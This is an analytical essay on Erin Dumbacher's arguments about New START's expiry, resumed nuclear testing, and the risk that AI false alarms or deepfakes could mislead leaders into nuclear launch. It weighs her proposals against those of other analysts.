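New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Nukes Without Limits?*, for which Dumbacher interviewed four American specialists, including Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's lead US negotiator. Dumbacher argued that both countries now seemed likely to deploy more weapons, and that the loss of information might matter as much as the loss of the limits.

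Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the negotiations, explained to her how this could happen. Before the pandemic, each side made 18 inspection visits a year. Without them, intelligence estimates become less precise and commanders become more cautious. In an example with invented figures, analysts who once estimated that Russia had 1,500 to 1,560 deployed warheads might now estimate 1,300 to 2,100. A commander who has to prepare for the worst will plan against 2,100 and ask for more weapons, even if Russia has added none. But the inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, so this problem began before the treaty expired.

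The treaty also barred each country from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor its forces. Dumbacher worried that if an early warning satellite stopped working now, analysts would be quicker to suspect an attack. This danger is more immediate than an arms race because it could arise within hours, while adding warheads to missiles takes years.

Her interviewees disagreed about whether the United States should add any. By some estimates it could deploy another 1,900 within a decade, which would more than double the old limit. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, wanted a modest increase because China's growing force gives American planners more targets. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, replied that Russia and China would add more too, "and you're back with the same problem that you started with". Dumbacher leaned towards Vaynman, writing that a cycle of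 action and reaction would be hard to avoid.

The answer may differ for Russia and China. Russia keeps more warheads in reserve than the United States does and could easily match an American increase. China fits Vaynman's argument less well. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, and New START limited American deployments for nearly all of that time. American restraint evidently did not stop the build-up, although a large American increase might still speed it up.

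Dumbacher proposed five priorities for new talks with Moscow, in addition to verified limits on long-range weapons:

- dealing with shorter-range "battlefield" nuclear weapons;
- renewing the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites;
- addressing Russia's unusual new delivery systems;
- exchanging data again;
- setting up a standing body to resolve disputes.

The satellite promise, the data exchange and the disputes body don't require the two sides to agree on weapon numbers. They are probably the easiest measures to negotiate, and they bear most directly on the risk of a mistaken warning.

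She also warned that insisting on China's participation might be a "poison pill" for a deal with Russia. Events have supported her so far. When Trump said in October 2026 that three-way talks were under way, a Chinese spokesman called the demand for China to take part "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic".

### Why testing would help China

The other piece, *Will Trump's Nuclear Testing Order Prompt a Global Race?*, came out in October 2025, within days of a social media post in which Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests to resume. Dumbacher first distinguished between two kinds of tests that Trump had conflated in the post. The Pentagon regularly tests missiles without warheads. The Energy Department is responsible for exploding warheads in tests, and it has not done so since 1992.

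She argued that China would gain the most if explosive nuclear tests resumed around the world. The United States carried out more than a thousand before it stopped, and its scientists still use the data in computer models. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories certify that the stockpile works. Another test would therefore teach the United States little, whereas China is expanding its arsenal and has more to learn. Russia and China both have sites where they could test if the United States did.

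Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, had taken the opposite view and wanted testing to resume so that the United States could stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles. Dumbacher's case is stronger as long as Russia and China are not testing, as she says they aren't. If either were secretly conducting small tests, it would already be learning from them, and American restraint would achieve less than she supposes. Even then, an open American test would give both countries an excuse for larger ones.

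Her CISSM talk was about how nuclear-armed states keep a limited conflict from growing. Dumbacher doubts that a modern crisis would follow the model of Cold War strategists, who pictured escalation as a ladder that the two sides climb one rung at a time. She used recent conflicts between nuclear powers to examine how new technology gives leaders more options and more ways to go wrong.

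## What does she argue about AI and nuclear weapons?

Dumbacher's fullest statement on AI is *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published on December 29, 2025. Dumbacher (2025) argues that AI could cause a nuclear war by misinforming the people who control the weapons. This worries her more than the possibility that a government might let a machine decide to launch. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, she notes, and Biden and Xi affirmed human control in the statement that CFR credits her with drafting.

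### A false alarm or a fake video

She describes two ways a leader could wrongly believe an attack is under way. An AI tool that interprets early warning data could report missiles that don't exist, or a deepfake (a convincing fabricated or altered recording) could spread through social media or the news and mislead a president or an adviser.

Dumbacher's precedent for the false alarm is a Soviet case from September 1983, when an early warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. Dumbacher writes that Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire if he had judged otherwise.

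The Petrov case supports her only in part. The Soviet system contained no AI in the modern sense, so keeping AI out of a warning system does not make it safe. The case does show how much can depend on one person who is willing to disbelieve a machine. Dumbacher doubts that Petrov's successors would be as sceptical. AI systems usually can't show how they reached a conclusion, and she cites research finding that people with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to it instead of checking for errors, even on national security. Warning crews drill constantly and are not average users, so the finding probably applies better to White House advisers, who would see a summary of the warning and not the data behind it.

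Dumbacher cites real deepfakes. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another fake led people to believe that Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilization. Dumbacher points out that Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. She argues that an American leader who had watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally.

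A fake video could not do this alone, because it can't put missiles on a radar screen. In both of her examples, the video changes how people interpret a real event. The danger is therefore narrower than her title suggests, but also harder to dismiss, because nuclear-armed countries often test missiles and hold exercises.

The two dangers can also combine. Dumbacher explains that officials who want to verify a warning may look at satellite data on known bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to report to their superiors and how to present it. Suppose the warning software mistakenly reports a launch from Siberia, and an aide who searches the news for context finds a fabricated clip of Putin announcing a strike. The president would hear that a second source supports the warning, though both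 the warning and the clip are false.

### Why a few minutes would be enough

Most deepfakes of politicians don't fool anyone important for long, because the supposed victim goes on television or a journalist finds the original footage. A correction that takes two hours is quick enough in an ordinary crisis, but far too slow for a president who has less than ten minutes to decide, can order a launch alone, and cannot recall a missile afterwards. Dumbacher's argument depends on these conditions at least as much as on AI. She acknowledges that a president may also wait until after an attack lands, so the disaster she describes requires both a deception and a decision to launch immediately.

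She also argues that AI for early warning would have too little data to train on, because there is no recorded missile attack to learn from. Engineers would have to rely on missile tests, space-tracking data and computer-generated examples instead.

This point is stronger for missed attacks than for false alarms. Engineers can run a new model on decades of sensor records from when no nuclear attack took place and count its false alarms. Conventional wars also provide records of real launches. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in this year's war with the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). But the records don't include a nuclear crisis in which an enemy is trying to fool the model. The model would also have to be extremely accurate. If it judged the data every ten seconds and wrongly reported an attack once in a million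 judgements, it would produce about three false alarms a year.

Dumbacher loosely calls such errors "hallucinations". She describes both hallucination and spoofing as large language models predicting inaccurate patterns or facts. But spoofing is something an adversary does to a system, and software that reads infrared data doesn't have to be a language model.

The distinction matters because hallucination rates for language models are easy to misapply. A typical test measures how often a model makes up an answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. A good score on general knowledge is a poor guide to how often a detector would mistake a cloud for a missile, or how it would behave when somebody feeds it false signals.

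### What she would do about it

Dumbacher doesn't oppose military AI in general. She is comfortable with software that schedules maintenance for destroyers, translates foreign documents or spots differences between pictures of bombers on an airfield taken on two different days. Within NC3, the nuclear command network, she would limit AI and automation to cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as making sure backup power comes on. That last task closely resembles the Minuteman power switch that she and Stoutland rated low-risk in 2020.

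Her other proposals range from office procedure to presidential power, and they don't all address the same danger.

| Proposal | Against a false alarm from AI | Against a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of early warning and command systems | Yes, though older software can fail too | No |
| Reserve the launch decision for humans | No, if the human believes the alarm | No, if the human believes the video |
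| Label intelligence that AI produced or altered | Yes, if the label reaches the decision-maker | Very little, since forgers won't label their work |
| Allow only verified, unaltered data in emergency conferences | Only if someone checks the warning independently | Yes, but not on a president's own phone |
| Improve crisis hotlines | Yes, if the other side answers and is believed | Yes, on the same condition |
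| Make presidents consult congressional leaders before a first strike | Probably not | Sometimes |
| Require time for intelligence staff to validate the information | Yes | Yes |

Dumbacher asks all nuclear-armed states to agree to human control "as a first step". Governments find this proposal the easiest to accept, but it protects least against deception. It is a reasonable barrier to automated launch, though she explains in her essay why it would not stop a deceived person from launching nuclear weapons.

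A less obvious flaw in requiring consultation before a first strike is that nobody would apply the rule after a false warning. If a president saw a false warning of 200 Russian missiles and ordered a launch, the United States would be striking first, but the president and everyone else in the emergency conference would think that Russia already had. The rule would help if a fake video persuaded a president that an enemy was about to attack and he wanted to strike first, because members of Congress might ask where the video came from.

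She writes that Washington has a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing. This isn't quite right, because the US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, although Chinese officials have not always answered it. The crisis memorandum that the two militaries promised this autumn might help if it covers who answers and how quickly.

Dumbacher's best proposal is to allow time to validate the information, because it works whatever the source of the error. It is also the most demanding, since a waiting period could stop a mistaken retaliation only if it applied when missiles appeared to be on their way. In practice, the United States would be giving up launch on warning. Dumbacher comes close to saying this when she writes that the country has forces that could survive an attack and strike back, so "accuracy should take precedence over speed". She doesn't say how long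 the wait should be or whether a president could override it. Defenders of prompt launch would object that an enemy who knew about a mandatory delay could plan around it, but that enemy would have little to gain because the submarines at sea would still be there.

### "Off-limits", but partly automated

The essay is unclear about whether AI should have any role in early warning. Dumbacher lists early warning among the areas that "should be off-limits for AI", but she also writes that efforts to confirm a launch from satellite or radar data "should remain only partially automated". She adds that AI tools that combine data should not replace the people who report incoming missiles.

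These statements are compatible if "automated" refers to software that follows handwritten rules and "AI" refers to machine learning. A program could match a satellite detection to a radar track, but a trained model could not be used to decide what either sensor had detected. However, her list of acceptable uses of "AI and automation" in NC3 groups the two together and leaves out confirming warnings. If the point is only that tools should not *replace* human operators, a trained model could still advise them, which is a much weaker rule than a ban.

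To carry out Dumbacher's full ban, the Pentagon would also probably have to remove some existing tools as well as refuse new ones. Early warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Attendees at a Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing (FAS, 2025). In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, according to a speech by Daryl Kimball that appears in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That mission includes conventional as well as nuclear work, so the remark doesn't prove that AI interprets missile warnings.

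### A harder line than before

At NTI, Dumbacher had been more open to machine learning in early warning. She and Stoutland thought it could make warnings more reliable overall, and would have allowed its use once a system passed demanding tests. In the 2025 essay, she argues that humans must stay in control of early warning "until engineers can prevent problems inherent to AI". If a problem is inherent, engineers may reduce it but can hardly prevent it, so this condition might never be met.

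She doesn't mention her earlier position or explain the change. Part of the reason may be that deepfakes and chatbots that state falsehoods confidently had become a much greater concern since 2020. The administration had also become keener on AI. In July 2025, its action plan called for using AI "aggressively" across the Pentagon, and the Pentagon asked Congress for money to add new technology to NC3. She may have concluded that she wasn't going to get the careful testing she had asked for. But her earlier position was easier to defend, because it allowed that a well-tested model might make fewer mistakes than the equipment it replaced, and the essay doesn't show that it couldn't.

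Most of her 2026 articles for the Council on Foreign Relations are about other subjects, including New START, talks with Iran and a Saudi nuclear deal. She probably spoke at an Arms Control Association briefing on the risks of AI in nuclear operations on September 11, 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and panelist, thanked "Erin, Matthew, and Herb" for joining him, and the Council's archive of her work includes a conference held by the association.

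### The case for AI in early warning

Chris McGuire, who now works with Dumbacher at CFR, holds nearly the opposite view on early warning. He told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for warning and detection, and would restrict it only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by Scharre and Depp (2026), revisits their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

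The best reason to side with McGuire is that faster processing could give a president a few more minutes to decide. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them, which may cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. If AI found such a weapon two minutes earlier, an officer would have two more minutes to check whether the detection was real. Dumbacher's ban would give up that extra time, and she doesn't say how else to gain it.

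But McGuire's rule has the same gap as the 2024 commitment, because it protects the decision but not the information behind it. One possible compromise is to use a trained model to check alarms but never to raise them. Warnings would come only from conventional software and two kinds of sensor, and officers could use the model to look for signs of a false alarm. The model might lead them to doubt a real attack, but for a country whose submarines can retaliate later, that mistake is less dangerous than starting a war.

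### Systems outside the warning network

Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that even a strict ban on AI in early warning would leave out much other software that influences nuclear decisions. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, he writes, and a "staggering number" of conventional sensors, networks and weapons feed into them or could. AI in any of these might affect what a president believes, and the people making the decision might not know it was involved.

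Suppose an image-recognition tool labels 12 trucks near a Russian base as mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes the number in a report on conventional forces, and a second analyst cites that report in a briefing on Russia's nuclear alert level. By then the figure looks like ordinary intelligence. Dumbacher's ban would not cover the tool, because it is not part of early warning. Her labelling proposal would help, but only if both analysts kept the label with the number.

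Shanahan likewise wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he warns that its output can enter nuclear planning without attribution. Shanahan (2026) was more emphatic in his September 2026 speech, published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, arguing that the most consequential risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe rather than from giving it authority over weapons. This is close to Dumbacher's view, but he doubts that anyone can completely separate AI from nuclear systems.

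Even accurate information can cause trouble. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. Some of Dumbacher's remedies could make that worse. An analyst with a free afternoon can use a label on every machine-made image and a note on the origin of every report, but a president with eight minutes may not take them in. Staff would have to check them before the conference began.

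### Would leaders listen to a machine?

The main claim of an article in AI Frontiers is that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to AI, because political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give away the most important decision of their lives. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

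This is persuasive about automated launch, but that was never Dumbacher's main fear. The article also argues that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice. That may be true of a president who knowingly consults a chatbot. In the false alarm she describes, a general would tell him that missiles were coming, and he might not know that a trained model had produced the warning, in which case his distrust of AI would not protect him.

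The article supports her argument about deepfakes. It reports that fabricated material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. It does not connect any of these cases to a nuclear alert.

Dumbacher's essay seems to have drawn little direct criticism. *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, published by Detector Media, a Ukrainian outlet that tracks disinformation, names her and summarizes her argument without disputing it. McGuire, Shanahan and AI Frontiers address the same questions without mentioning the essay, so readers have to infer where they disagree with her.
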